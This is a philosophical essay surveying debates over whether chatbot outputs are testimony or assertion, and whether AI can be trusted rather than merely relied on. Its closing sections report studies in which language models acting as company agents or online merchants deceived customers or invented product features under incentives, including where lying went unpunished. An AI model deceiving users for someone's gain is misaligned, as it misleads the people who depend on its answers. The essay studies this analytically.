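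Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, would drop the "quasi". The paper defends "technological testimony" as a category that already includes AI, and adds that accepting it calls for rules about its use. This view has the advantage of simplicity, and Lackey's definition gives it some support. If a woman gets a helpful message from her bank and reasonably takes it as information, it would be odd if the message counted as testimony only when a clerk, rather than a program, wrote it. But her reasons for believing the message might depend on a clerk having written it. She may be assuming that a clerk looked at her account and would be in trouble for getting it wrong. If there was no clerk, calling the message testimony doesn't give her another reason to believe it.

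### Whether machines can assert anything

A speaker who asserts something puts it forward as true. Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot's output even has a meaning. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that it is literally meaningless, and that users play a game of make-believe in which it means something. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the more natural view that when Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has a meaning and can be true. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing that such systems have minds and perform full speech acts. The dispute about meaning makes little difference to a user, since even Mallory thinks that people can gain knowledge from the game.

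The case for machine assertion starts with an airport announcement. Freiman and Miller ask why it should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words over the same loudspeaker. The two announcements sound the same and have the same function, and passengers seem to learn the gate from them in the same way. Bernard Williams gave a traditional answer in 1973, that assertion involves deciding whether to say what one believes. A person can assert what she doesn't believe, but Williams thought that a machine whose output departs from its internal state has broken down. Defenders of machine assertion can accept his use of the word, call the output "quasi-assertion", and still maintain that it passes on information in the same way, because the hearer only needs the sentence to reliably reflect the information behind it.

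Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, tries to show that it does not pass on information in the same way. The argument builds on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that conversation is a joint activity in which speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. It goes as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", which means that she is disposed to take account of what her listener wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly.
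2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari defends the second step by arguing that in a joint activity, respect calls for respect in return. Someone who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing. Since the user owes the chatbot no respect, Almotahari concludes that it has none for her.

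This seems to me the weakest part of the argument, because it infers how a model is disposed to behave from what people owe it. Almotahari allows that an adult can talk respectfully to a small child who owes nothing in return, because the adult is carrying the conversation. A model that knows far more than its user might be in a similar position, and then the user's freedom to close the tab would be no evidence of how the model is disposed to behave. Almotahari also cites researchers who attribute false outputs to training that rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true. That describes the early stage of training well, but developers now also reward correct answers.

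Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that an asserter must be open to sanction. Álvarez and Espinosa take this to mean that others keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility is bad for her. A language model could meet the first two requirements, but losing credibility is not bad for it, even if it is bad for the company that sells it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) similarly argues that only a moral agent can assert something. Marsili's *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* suggests that machine outputs satisfy different definitions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people have conflicting intuitions about them.

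Users do not have to settle this argument. Almotahari concedes that a sufficiently accurate model could pass on knowledge without asserting anything, and compares it with a reliable clock or the signals that macaques give each other. Borrowing Edward Craig's terms, Almotahari calls such a source an "indicator" rather than an "informant". People can still learn from an indicator, but they need to find out how accurate it is.

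### Treating a machine as if it were a testifier

Bell thinks that philosophers have spent too much effort on new concepts, because whatever they call a chatbot's output, someone who gets conflicting answers from two chatbots still has to decide which to believe. He proposes to model the machine as a testifier. This means reasoning about it as if it were a person giving testimony without believing that it is one, just as a chemist can model atoms with wooden balls without believing that atoms are made of wood.

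He borrows rules for good analogies from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The model and the real thing must share observable features, those features must give the model the property of interest, and no known difference between the two should break that connection. For the two chatbots, the model is a choice between two human experts. Someone making that choice can look at the experts' track records, whether other experts agree with them, and what interests might bias them. These matter because they bear on who is likely to be right, and chatbots have track records, rivals and biases too.

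Bell's longer example comes from Amber Ross, who adapted Hardwig's account of deference to experts. Ross's minimum conditions for deferring to an opaque AI, one whose workings people cannot follow, are:

- Neither people nor transparent programs have done the task at the scale at which the AI will do it.
- Transparent programs cannot in practice do it.
- Nobody can satisfactorily explain the AI's workings in the time available.

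Bell shows why this takes more than replacing "expert" with "AI". If the first condition required only that no person or transparent program had done the task, it would seem to excuse people from tasks they could easily do themselves. Anyone using the model has to ask why deference was reasonable in the human case.

The proposal suits questions about the role a source plays better than questions about what the source is like inside. Bell admits that it will not directly reveal which kinds of training a language model needs before its outputs justify belief. I think its limits go further. His own list of differences between people and AI systems includes sincerity and exposure to the consequences of being wrong, which are close to the facts about people on which Hume based belief in witnesses. So the comparison with an expert whose record is available works well, but the one with a stranger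 giving directions to a petrol station fails, because there the listener depends on what strangers are generally like. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) similarly argues that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but cannot be a credible ordinary testifier on any of the main theories of testimony.

### Four models of learning from AI

John Greco has proposed four models of how people come to know things from generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images and the like. The programme for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026) lists them, and they can be understood roughly like this:

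- **External instrument.** The user reads the output as she would read a gauge. This suits a program that does one job, such as finding nodules in chest X-rays, because people can test it on that job. It suits a chatbot less well, since a good record on chemistry says little about its answers on tax law.
- **Artificial agent.** The machine is itself a source that has knowledge and passes it on. This fits the way people put follow-up questions to chatbots, but it runs into all the disputes about intention and assertion.
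- **Extended agent.** The machine becomes part of the user's own thinking, as a notebook might for someone with a bad memory. That is plausible for a tool she uses every day and keeps an eye on, and much less so for a system she is trying for the first time.
- **Group agent.** The machine belongs to a group that knows things together, as the 99 physicists perhaps did. This works if other members of the group check what the machine produces, but usually nobody at the company has seen the answer a chatbot gives.

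Greco leans towards using different models for different technologies. A single chatbot may need more than one model, depending on how it produced each answer.

### One sentence about rain from three sources

Suppose a woman reads "It will rain tomorrow" on a digital barometer, which displays this sentence whenever air pressure has dropped far enough. She is justified in believing it if she knows that falling pressure often comes before rain and has reason to think the device works. She could also rely on its track record. If it displayed the sentence on 50 evenings and rain followed on 40 of them, she can be about 80% confident, even if she has never heard of air pressure. A picture of an umbrella, displayed under the same conditions, would give her the same evidence.

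Now suppose that a forecaster who has studied the charts tells her the same thing and invites her to believe it on that basis. If the forecaster is competent and honest, the woman can know it will rain without seeing the charts herself. Reductionists would add that she needs evidence that forecasters are usually right, which most adults have. But if the forecaster expected a dry day and was lying to keep people off the roads, the woman would not know it was going to rain, even if it did.

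It matters a great deal whether a chatbot has looked anything up. If it ran a search, found the weather service's forecast and added it to the text, the output is best understood as a report of what someone else said. Ted Mark proposes four conditions under which a belief based on such a report is justified. There must be an authority on the subject, the authority must have asserted the claim, the model must reliably report what the authority asserted, and the user must justifiably believe that it does. The woman then depends on the forecaster for the forecast and on the chatbot only to pass it on. The chatbot might pick up yesterday's forecast or one for a town with the same name in another country, but she can open the forecast and check.

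If the chatbot did not search, and nobody put current weather data into the conversation, she has almost no reason to believe its answer. Its training ended before anyone made a forecast for tomorrow, so the chatbot has no assertion to relay, and it has no access to the air pressure. At best the answer reflects how often it rains in that place at that time of year, though it may read exactly like one based on a search.

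*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that language models inherit the products of human testimony without inheriting the standing of a testifier. On this view, a model trained on thousands of weather forecasts does not inherit the meteorologists' standing. The human testimony behind its output supports believing that output only where the corrections people made to fit the facts have survived training. The paper predicts that training will preserve general patterns more consistently than details such as who said something, where it came from and what reasons there were to doubt it. If so, the same chatbot without a search could be a good source on why falling pressure often brings rain, which textbooks have explained many times, but useless for predicting tomorrow's weather.

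### What the classification changes in practice

People tend to treat chatbots as speakers in ordinary use. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people argue with chatbots, get annoyed when chatbots evade a question, and cite their answers, while some researchers and developers treat every output as data to verify. The difference is clearest before a user has any evidence about the system. If she regards it as a speaker, she may believe it by default, even though Hume's reasons for believing strangers do not apply to it. For a new chatbot, or a new kind of question, it is safer to start by treating the system as an instrument and asking for a track record.

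The classification also affects how to interpret a confident tone or an apology. A doctor who sounds certain is risking her reputation, and if she apologises for a mistake, she may be more careful next time. A chatbot's confident tone is part of its output and deserves only the weight that tests support. If it apologises, that is no evidence that its next answer in the same conversation will be better.

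Whether a machine is a speaker or an instrument also matters when someone passes its answer on. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people have to treat what others tell them as assertions, because they can seldom verify it. If a woman tells her friends that it will rain tomorrow, they will take her word for it and assume she has some basis for saying so. If she only copied the sentence from a chatbot, she should tell them so or check the forecast first.

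The distinction matters in court because hearsay rules restrict the use of statements that people made outside the courtroom, so a judge has to decide whether a program's output counts as one. In *Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted*, Zhou (2025) examines how the hearsay rule in England's Criminal Justice Act 2003 would apply to a chatbot's opinions, and uses "chatbot testimony" only as a metaphor.

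Calling a machine a speaker or an instrument does not change how reliable it is. A source that is wrong about rain half the time is unreliable, whether it is a barometer, a forecaster or a chatbot. A company also does not escape liability by treating its chatbot as a separate speaker. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected a German medical practice's defence that its website chatbot, which had allegedly misled consumers, was a third party.

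## Deciding whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

A user who treats a chatbot as an instrument can rely on it as she relies on a thermometer. Whether she could also trust it, in the sense that makes betrayal possible, became a public policy question in 2019, when the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The guidelines later inspired the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The group wanted three things to be trustworthy: the people and organisations that design and use AI, the wider social and technical systems around it, and the technology itself. It acknowledged that people do not usually call machines trustworthy, but applied the word to AI anyway.

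Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called this idea "conceptual nonsense" because he thought that only humans could be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) defends the term but sets out the argument against it fairly. According to that argument, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill or adheres to moral obligations. AI systems do none of this, so they cannot be trustworthy. On Metzinger's view, calling a chatbot untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy, because neither word applies to machines.

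### Ryan's three accounts of trust

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues for the same conclusion by testing AI against three accounts of trust. On all three, trusting someone to do something involves being confident that they will do it, believing that they are competent to do it, and being vulnerable if they don't. Ryan imagines a friend who promises to climb Everest with him. He cannot trust the friend to come if the friend never follows through on plans, or to reach the summit if the friend is hopelessly unfit, however sincere the promise. AI can meet all three conditions. Passengers can be confident that a self-driving car will get them home, the car may be competent to do it, and they may be hurt if it fails.

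The rational account treats trust as only a prediction, based mainly on past behaviour, that someone will do what is needed. AI meets this account, so Ryan has to show that the account does not describe trust at all. He uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal action. Employees who know this can rely on him to behave well, but they do not trust him, so he could disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan also uses the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, yet one of them may trust that person while another does not. People even trust those with a bad record, as former enemies must when they sign a peace treaty. These are good reasons to think that trust between people is more than prediction.

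Ryan's affective account combines Baier's goodwill account with Jones's responsiveness account, so the trusted person must be moved by the fact that someone is counting on her. Ryan argues that AI does not meet this condition because it has no feelings, so its decisions do not matter to it. A program can imitate an emotional reaction, but he regards the imitation as a response that somebody defined in advance.

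That last point fits a language model badly, because nobody writes its answers in advance. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is about to give her child medicine based on its answer. Her sentence is part of the model's input and may make the answer more careful, so in one sense her reliance on the model affects what it does. To exclude this case, Ryan needs the stronger claim that being moved requires feeling something. He makes that claim, but someone who cares mainly about how the trusted party behaves could reject it.

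Normative accounts of trust, such as Hawley's commitment account, concern what the trusted party ought to do. Ryan thinks this kind of trust requires someone who understands what others expect of her, is free to refuse when refusing is right, and deserves blame if she fails without a good reason. For example, a man who has promised to keep a friend's secret should break his promise if the secret is that the friend has a politician locked in the basement. Ryan argues that AI cannot bear this kind of responsibility, and that calling it trustworthy would help companies avoid their own. That danger is real, but it would be a reason not to call a machine trustworthy even if it were, so the case against trusting machines rests on the claim that nobody can properly blame one.

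One of Ryan's examples, borrowed from the philosopher Herman Tavani, supports that claim less well than it seems to. Tavani imagines telling the robot chauffeur of a self-driving car to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani says that the robot disappointed him but did not betray him, since its code left it no alternative. A human chauffeur who refused in order to protect the passengers might not have betrayed him either, so the example is a poor test of the difference between people and machines.

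Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and sets aside general AI, which could handle unfamiliar tasks without human help, as speculative. A chatbot that answers questions about tax law, writes software and plans a holiday does not fit his description of narrow AI very well. But his reasons have little to do with how many tasks a system can do, and they would also rule out a general system without feelings or responsibility. His argument leaves room for a future machine that had both. Zanotti and colleagues also allow that a machine with consciousness, intentions and free will could be trustworthy, though they regard such machines as conjecture. Others think only living things can be trusted, which would exclude these machines too. Someone could refute Ryan by showing that a machine has the feelings and responsibility he thinks it lacks, or that trustworthiness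 does not require them.

### Obligations that come from functions

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. For example, a man is trustworthy about collecting the children from school if he is disposed to meet his obligation to collect them. Goodwill may make someone more trustworthy, they argue, but it is not necessary.

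Machines do not make promises, so Simion and Kelp derive their obligations from their functions:

1. A heart has the function of pumping blood.
2. Because of this function, there are facts about what a heart should do. It should beat at a certain rate and, when properly connected to arteries and veins, pump blood by doing so.
3. AI systems have functions too. These come either from what their designers intended or from a history of successful performance.
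4. So there are facts about what AI systems should do.
5. An AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do these things in the way it was designed or selected to do them.

A program that diagnoses cancer is trustworthy at diagnosis if it is disposed to get diagnoses right, by the intended means, in the conditions it was made for.

The doubtful step is from what a thing should do to what it is obliged to do. A heart that stops should have kept beating, but it has not violated an obligation. The philosopher Dong-yong Choi objected that having a function does not oblige a thing to fulfil it. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) replied to their critics that the obligation holds only when a thing is functioning normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs in a car violates no obligation. This reply narrows the obligation but doesn't explain why there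 is one.

The same step matters to Kelp and Simion's reply to Fei Song, who objected that if AI can be trustworthy, it must be able to betray people, which seems wrong. They answer that AI may be able to betray people. Hawley's colleague with the extra lunches could not betray anyone because nobody was entitled to expect lunch from him, whereas people are entitled to expect a machine to perform its function. But when an airport loudspeaker sends a passenger to the wrong gate, she holds the airport to that expectation, not the loudspeaker.

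Another objection concerns machines whose functions are bad for their users. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks the account works well for cancer diagnosis, where the program's function is to represent something correctly. But the function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching. If it did this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, as it might, the account would seem to make it fully trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but add that it would not be at preventing conspiracy theories. They compare it to a gang member who promptly kills anyone his boss tells him to. He is a trustworthy gang member, though what he does is abhorrent.

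Their answer is consistent, but it means that a user must know a chatbot's function before she can learn anything from hearing it called "trustworthy". Its developers may want it to give true answers, to please the people who compare answers during post-training, and to keep customers coming back. A flattering mistake might serve the last two aims better than an unwelcome truth. If the chatbot's function is to please, then a disposition to please makes it trustworthy in that respect, but this should not reassure a user who asks it whether a mole is cancerous.

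Kelp and Simion's account applies to any machine that has a function, present or future, and to a thermostat as much as to a language model. The account would be wrong if functions created standards without creating obligations, or if something could meet all its obligations and still be untrustworthy. Critics think the recommendation system is an example of the second case.

They also argue that we need an account on which AI can be trustworthy, because AI is already much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and patients who do not trust it may refuse to rely on it. This is a good reason to want patients to accept accurate diagnoses, but it does not show that the machine deserves trust as well as reliance. Accuracy figures might be enough to persuade the same patients to rely on it.

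### What people need the concept for

Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also concludes that people should not apply trust to AI, but he starts from what trust does for people. Drawing on Karen Jones's and Thomas Simpson's work on how the concept arose, he argues that people are vulnerable because they depend on one another, and that trust helps them overcome this vulnerability. A babysitter who knows that a parent is counting on her has an extra reason to take care, so the parent's trust can make the child safer. Trust has this effect only when the trusted party can respond to it. Al thinks that animals and institutions could do so but narrow AI cannot, and that people should direct their trust to those who can respond to it and take responsibility.

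This argument is better than pointing out that machines are not human, because it explains why someone might trust a dog or a hospital but not a chess program. It also separates Al from Ryan, who groups a dog that tears up the couch with a broken lift, as things that can only disappoint their owners.

Al's argument excludes only systems that cannot respond to trust, and an experiment could test whether a chatbot can. Researchers could ask it thousands of questions, tell it in half the cases that the user will act on the answer without checking, and compare how often it is right. If it were right more often in those cases, telling the chatbot that someone trusted it would do for users part of what trusting a babysitter does for parents. Al could reply that a real response to trust requires understanding what trust is. But if the purpose of trust is to make vulnerable people safer, it is hard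 to see why better answers would not count as a response.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, doubts that the purpose of trust will settle the question, because people can want the concept for more than one purpose. He treats "trust" as a problem in conceptual engineering, the attempt to work out which concepts it would be best to have. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Viehoff compares narrow concepts of trust, which apply only to agents with advanced capacities, with broad ones that also apply to objects. His main example of a broad concept comes from C. Thi Nguyen, who thinks that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning its reliability, so that a climber can trust a rope.

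Viehoff asks whether each kind of concept can distinguish trust from mere reliance, explain how trust can be rational and help people cooperate, account for how people feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. He finds that none is clearly best. Nguyen's concept oddly implies that the neighbours who used Kant as a clock trusted him as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would be on time. But a narrow concept does not distinguish between a driver who follows her satnav while watching the road signs and one who follows it without thinking, although the second driver takes a bigger risk.

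Viehoff also thinks that betrayal is a less precise test of trust than it seems. A teacher whose student misses an online appointment has trusted the student and is annoyed, but "betrayed" would be far too strong a word. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than ordinary disappointment. He suggests that both cases involve the sudden reversal of an expectation. This is a plausible account of how people feel, but it does not show that the violinist could reasonably resent the bow.

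He reaches this draw by assuming that everybody knows which concept they are using. Ryan and Al fear that people will use the broad concept while keeping expectations that belong to the narrow one, such as that a chatbot means well or shares its maker's responsibility. Viehoff replies that a narrow concept has its own drawback. If AI cannot be an object of trust, people cannot distrust it either and can only decline to rely on it. He thinks that distrust, with the wariness and anger it allows, is valuable when large companies sell systems that are hard to understand and that people more or less have to use. Open distrust may also push designers to do better.

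The loss is smaller than Viehoff suggests. Someone who uses the narrow concept can still distrust the company, check every answer its chatbot gives and tell other people to do the same. She just can't say that she distrusts the chatbot itself, though saying so might make people more watchful. Viehoff admits that this depends partly on how people behave. He cites evidence from Krügel and colleagues that laypeople seem more likely to trust untrustworthy AI than untrustworthy humans. This makes distrust more important, but it also makes it look risky to encourage people to talk about trusting AI.

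Viehoff's approach does not exclude any system in advance, and he sees some reason to prefer a moderate view like Philip Nickel's. On Nickel's account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic program if she lets it decide certain questions and expects it to perform as it should, but its designers are to blame for its failures. Evidence that talk of trusting machines made people less careful would count heavily against Viehoff's case for the broader concept.

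### Reliability first

Durán and Pozzi's survey of this debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), divides trust into reliance and an "extra factor". Philosophers mostly agree that trust in AI would require a reliable system, but they disagree about what else trust would require. Durán and Pozzi recommend dealing with reliability before asking whether people can trust AI in a morally loaded sense.

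Durán and Pozzi are right to be sceptical of some simple accounts of what trust adds to reliance. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues describe a doctor who compares a program's treatment recommendations with other evidence until she is satisfied, then stops checking. They say she now trusts the program. Durán and Pozzi ask why relying on something should require constant checking. Most people rely on their lamps without testing them every morning, so the doctor may still only be relying on the program, with less caution than before.

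Georg Starke and colleagues instead attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI. They compare it to the Berlin key, which helps to make people lock their doors because they cannot remove the key until they do. But if a key can be an agent in this sense, being an agent has little to do with deserving trust. Durán and Pozzi also doubt that such minimal agency could support the responsibility people expect of those they trust. Other writers avoid the problem by saying that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions behind it.

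To show that reliability is not enough, Durán and Pozzi describe a program that classifies people as criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. It would be unjust for a judge to imprison someone for the shape of their nose, however accurate the program was. But it would be equally unjust if the judge relied on an honest and well-meaning human expert who made the same kind of assessment. The example shows that even accurate information can be the wrong basis for a decision, but it does not identify anything that the machine lacks.

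For someone who has to decide whether an answer is true, reliability comes first, and this applies to future machines as much as to present ones. O'Neill's point about trusting people with bad records is a possible counterexample. Parents may have a good reason to leave a careless teenager in charge of the house, because trusting him might make him more responsible, but that would be a bad reason to believe him about the safe dose of a medicine.

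Coliva (2026), in *Hinges and AI*, applies her idea of hinge trust to machines. Hinge trust is a basic stance that involves no moral expectations, so a person could have it towards a machine that has no goodwill. In a talk at UC Irvine in February 2026, she argued that accounts based on trust between people have serious difficulty explaining how trust in AI, or "e-trust", is possible, and often confuse trust with trustworthiness. For example, a survey showing that millions of people trust chatbots would not show that any chatbot deserves that trust.

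It is less clear that most people who use chatbots have hinge trust in them. A child who had asked one about everything since she could talk might take its truthfulness for granted before she could judge it, as children do with their parents. An adult trying a chatbot for the first time can compare its answers with what she already knows, and if it gets several things wrong, she can stop believing it without rethinking everything else. Her attitude looks more like a habit or a provisional judgement than a hinge. If all trust in machines turned out to be like hers, Coliva's explanation would be unnecessary. Because hinge trust is an attitude that people have, whatever the machine is like, Coliva's account does not exclude any machine, but it also gives no way to decide which machines deserve to be believed.

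### What changes for the user

Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". Imagine two doctors who use the same diagnostic program, know its error rates and check the same proportion of its results. One says she trusts the program and the other says he only relies on it, but their patients receive the same treatment. Ryan and Nguyen could agree on everything the doctors do and still disagree about whether to call it trust.

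The choice between "trust" and "rely on" also doesn't determine whether the doctors know what is wrong with their patients. Even if Ryan is right that nobody can trust a machine, a doctor can still learn from a reliable program, as the physicist could learn from colleagues she merely relied on.

Goodwill makes a practical difference in situations that nobody has tested. A friend who cares about someone and realises that she is out of her depth has a reason to say so, even if her record includes nothing similar. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) explain in *Beyond the algorithm* that, in Confucian thought, a trustworthy person also has to judge whether keeping a promise is still right. Someone who promised to help a friend should not do so after learning that the friend has committed murder. If a machine has neither goodwill nor this kind of judgement, its users lack this reason for confidence.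 Its good record on common illnesses is then little evidence of how it will handle a rare one, unless separate tests show that it handles unfamiliar cases well or reliably indicates when it cannot.

Whether a machine responds to trust matters too. It often makes sense to tell a friend that a lot depends on her answer, because she may then check it again. A user can tell a chatbot the same thing, perhaps without harm, but should not believe the answer more firmly unless tests have shown that such statements improve accuracy.

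The two cases also call for different responses to a false statement. If a friend lied to protect herself, it is sensible to doubt what else she said about subjects where she had something to hide. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, its user should find out what kinds of question it gets wrong and check those answers more carefully. If the mistakes tend to favour the company that made the chatbot, the user has reason to be suspicious wherever the company's interests differ from her own, whether or not she calls this distrust of the machine.

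## Whether only a living thing can be worthy of trust

Passengers take some comfort in knowing that the pilot who tells them the plane is safe will be on board. If she is wrong, she will crash with them, so she has a strong reason to check before she speaks. A program that outputs the same sentence has no such reason. Ryan allowed that a future machine with feelings and responsibility might deserve trust, but some writers make the more basic objection that only a living thing has anything to lose.

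The Oxford physicist Andrew Steane, in *What AI needs to learn about dying*, argues that a person you can trust has ventured something of herself on what she says. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A speaker deserves trust only if she has ventured something on what she says, so that she will lose it if she proves untrustworthy.
2. Only a being that can suffer harm can venture anything.
3. Present machines cannot suffer harm.
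4. So present machines do not deserve trust.

Steane concludes that an AI would have to be able to suffer, and perhaps to die, to earn our trust. Death matters to him because it limits what a person can say and do, and so gives weight to all of it. The AI would need to understand that it was going to die fairly soon. It would also have to be unsure of a new life afterwards, unless lying would put that life at risk. A chatbot whose makers can restore it from a saved copy seems to fail this last condition. Yacobi (2025), in *The Ontological Barrier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that better programming will never make a machine aware of mortality, and that the risk from such machines comes from indifference rather than malice.

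Steane also suggests that a message may be worth more if the messenger sacrifices something for it, and gives the example of someone willing to die for a claim. He concedes that this does not guarantee the claim is correct. Unlike the pilot, who suffers only if she is wrong, the martyr dies whether or not he is right, so his death is good evidence that he believed the claim but weak evidence that it was true.

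Biologists have had a similar argument about animals. The handicap principle holds that a signal is honest because it is a burden to produce, like a peacock's tail. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) reject this in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, and *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports an experiment that tested the two ideas on people. On the trade-off view, a signal can be easy to produce and still be honest, provided that sending a false one would do the sender more harm than good. The argument that only a living thing can be worthy of trust therefore needs a speaker who loses something if her statement is false, rather than one who suffers merely for making it.

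### Whose vulnerability matters

The Danish philosopher and theologian K. E. Løgstrup, who wrote *The Ethical Demand* (1956), is usually cited for connecting trust with vulnerability. Ess (2020) builds on his work in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies*. Human beings have bodies, so they can be harmed and must depend on one another to survive. They tend to be prejudiced against strangers, but they usually lose those prejudices when they meet in person. Ess argues that people cannot meet an AI system in person and that it lacks emotion and practical judgement, so they can rely on it but not trust it.

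But in Løgstrup's account, the vulnerable person is the one who trusts. Stern (2020), in *Vulnerability, Trust, and Overdemandingness*, explains this with a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the station. By asking, she gives him power over which way she walks. He ought to use it for her good, not, for example, send her the wrong way so he can get the last seat on the train. If he doesn't know where the station is, he has no such power and no such duty.

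The stranger needs to know the way and to be someone who can owe her an honest answer. He would owe her the right directions even if nothing could ever hurt him, so Løgstrup gives little support to the first step of the argument. Ess could reply that people who share a weakness understand each other's needs better. That is often true, but a local who has never been lost can still give accurate directions.

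Depending on a machine does not always leave a person more vulnerable. In *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, Kropf (2025) describes an elderly person who needs a care robot's help to get out of bed. The robot might fail, but without it she may have to stay in bed.

### What being alive is supposed to add

The word "living" covers at least four different properties. A living thing has a metabolism, taking in energy and material to keep itself going. Many living things have feelings, and they also have something to lose. Some, adult humans at least, are answerable, meaning others can ask them for reasons and hold them to account.

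Metabolism alone contributes nothing to trustworthiness, since yeast has a metabolism and cannot vouch for anything. Feelings matter to accounts of trust that require goodwill, and they explain why a loss would be bad for the speaker, but they are not enough, since a newborn baby has feelings and cannot vouch for anything either. The pilot reassures the passengers because she has something to lose, and she would reassure them less if she had the same feelings but was speaking from the ground.

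Institutions are a good test because they do not eat or feel pain, but they can have something to lose and a reputation to protect. A hospital laboratory can lose its licence, its income and its good name, and patients believe its results. A newspaper can still have a reputation to protect after everyone who founded it has died. Even Ess, who sets a very high standard for trust, treats the public's loss of trust in the media as a serious problem, although the media have no body that anyone could meet.

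Patients may really be trusting the living people who work in the laboratory, and someone could defend the argument that way. But living people also build and sell chatbots, so if having people behind the answer is enough, the argument no longer separates a chatbot from a laboratory. The difference would have to lie in how closely those people's losses depend on whether a particular answer is true, which is a matter of accountability rather than of being alive.

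Living deceivers are less of a problem for the argument, which is only that life is necessary for trustworthiness, not that it is sufficient. But they do show that knowing a speaker is alive gives a hearer little reason to trust it. A swindler has a metabolism, feelings and a great deal to lose. Animals deceive too, and other animals sometimes punish them for it. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes an experiment on fish that signal with a stripe on the face. When researchers artificially darkened the stripe to make the signal false, the fish received 2.6 times as much aggression as fish with unaltered stripes.

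### When a self-interested speaker has reason to be honest

Having something to lose gives a speaker a reason to be honest only if lying is likely enough to cost her more than it brings in. Suppose a mechanic can make £300 by telling a customer that her car needs a new clutch when it doesn't. If she finds out, he will lose £2,000 in future business. With a 10% chance of being found out, the lie costs him £200 on average, so it pays. With a 20% chance it costs him £400, and honesty pays. In general, a speaker who cares only about his own interests has reason to be honest when

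*p* × *L* ≥ *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *L* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from lying. The mechanic's break-even point is 15%. This assumes that he keeps the £300 even if she catches him. If he would have to refund it as well, the break-even point falls to about 13%.

| Speaker | Gain from lying | Chance of being caught | Penalty | Average cost of lying | Does honesty pay? |
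|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic whose customers rarely check | £300 | 10% | £2,000 | £200 | No |
| Mechanic whose customers often check | £300 | 20% | £2,000 | £400 | Yes |
| Mechanic who emigrates tomorrow | £300 | 20% | £0 | £0 | No |
| Speaker with nothing to lose or gain | £0 | Any | £0 | £0 | It makes no difference |

The mechanic who is about to emigrate is the kind of speaker Steane's argument warns against. He has nothing to lose, and he is dangerous because he still has something to gain. A speaker with nothing to lose and nothing to gain only just meets the condition of having at least as much to lose as to gain. It has no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth or check its facts. A thermometer is in this position, and people believe it because of how it works.

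A chatbot with no interests of its own would be like the thermometer, except that somebody else may gain from what it outputs. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models in the role of a company's agent. The study first used a neutral question to confirm that the model had the information that a customer was entitled to something, then introduced an incentive to deny it and checked for false claims. Deception varied widely between model families and between topics. So even if a chatbot has nothing to gain, a user cannot infer that it will be honest.

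### Penalties without anyone to suffer them

The second step of the argument is that only a being that can suffer harm can risk anything. But a penalty can make signals more honest even if nobody feels it. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) describes a simulation in which 3,000 software agents signalled their strength and then fought over resources. The agents had no preference for honesty, and 85% of them began as deceivers. Winners took more from a loser that had sent a false signal. Agents that ran low on resources disappeared, and their replacements copied the strategies of better-off agents. Deception died out when the punishment was severe, but persisted when it was milder.

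Language models can also respond to penalties. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write product listings in a simulated online market. Even when told to be honest, models facing competition made up features in 63% to 80% of listings. The researchers then made complaints lower a merchant's star rating, and so its sales. After each drop, the program added a short note to the model's input reminding it to watch its reputation and sales. The models then made up far fewer features, but they kept making them up when lying did not affect their rating. Stating the rating rule in the instructions did not produce the same self-correction in the models' reasoning.

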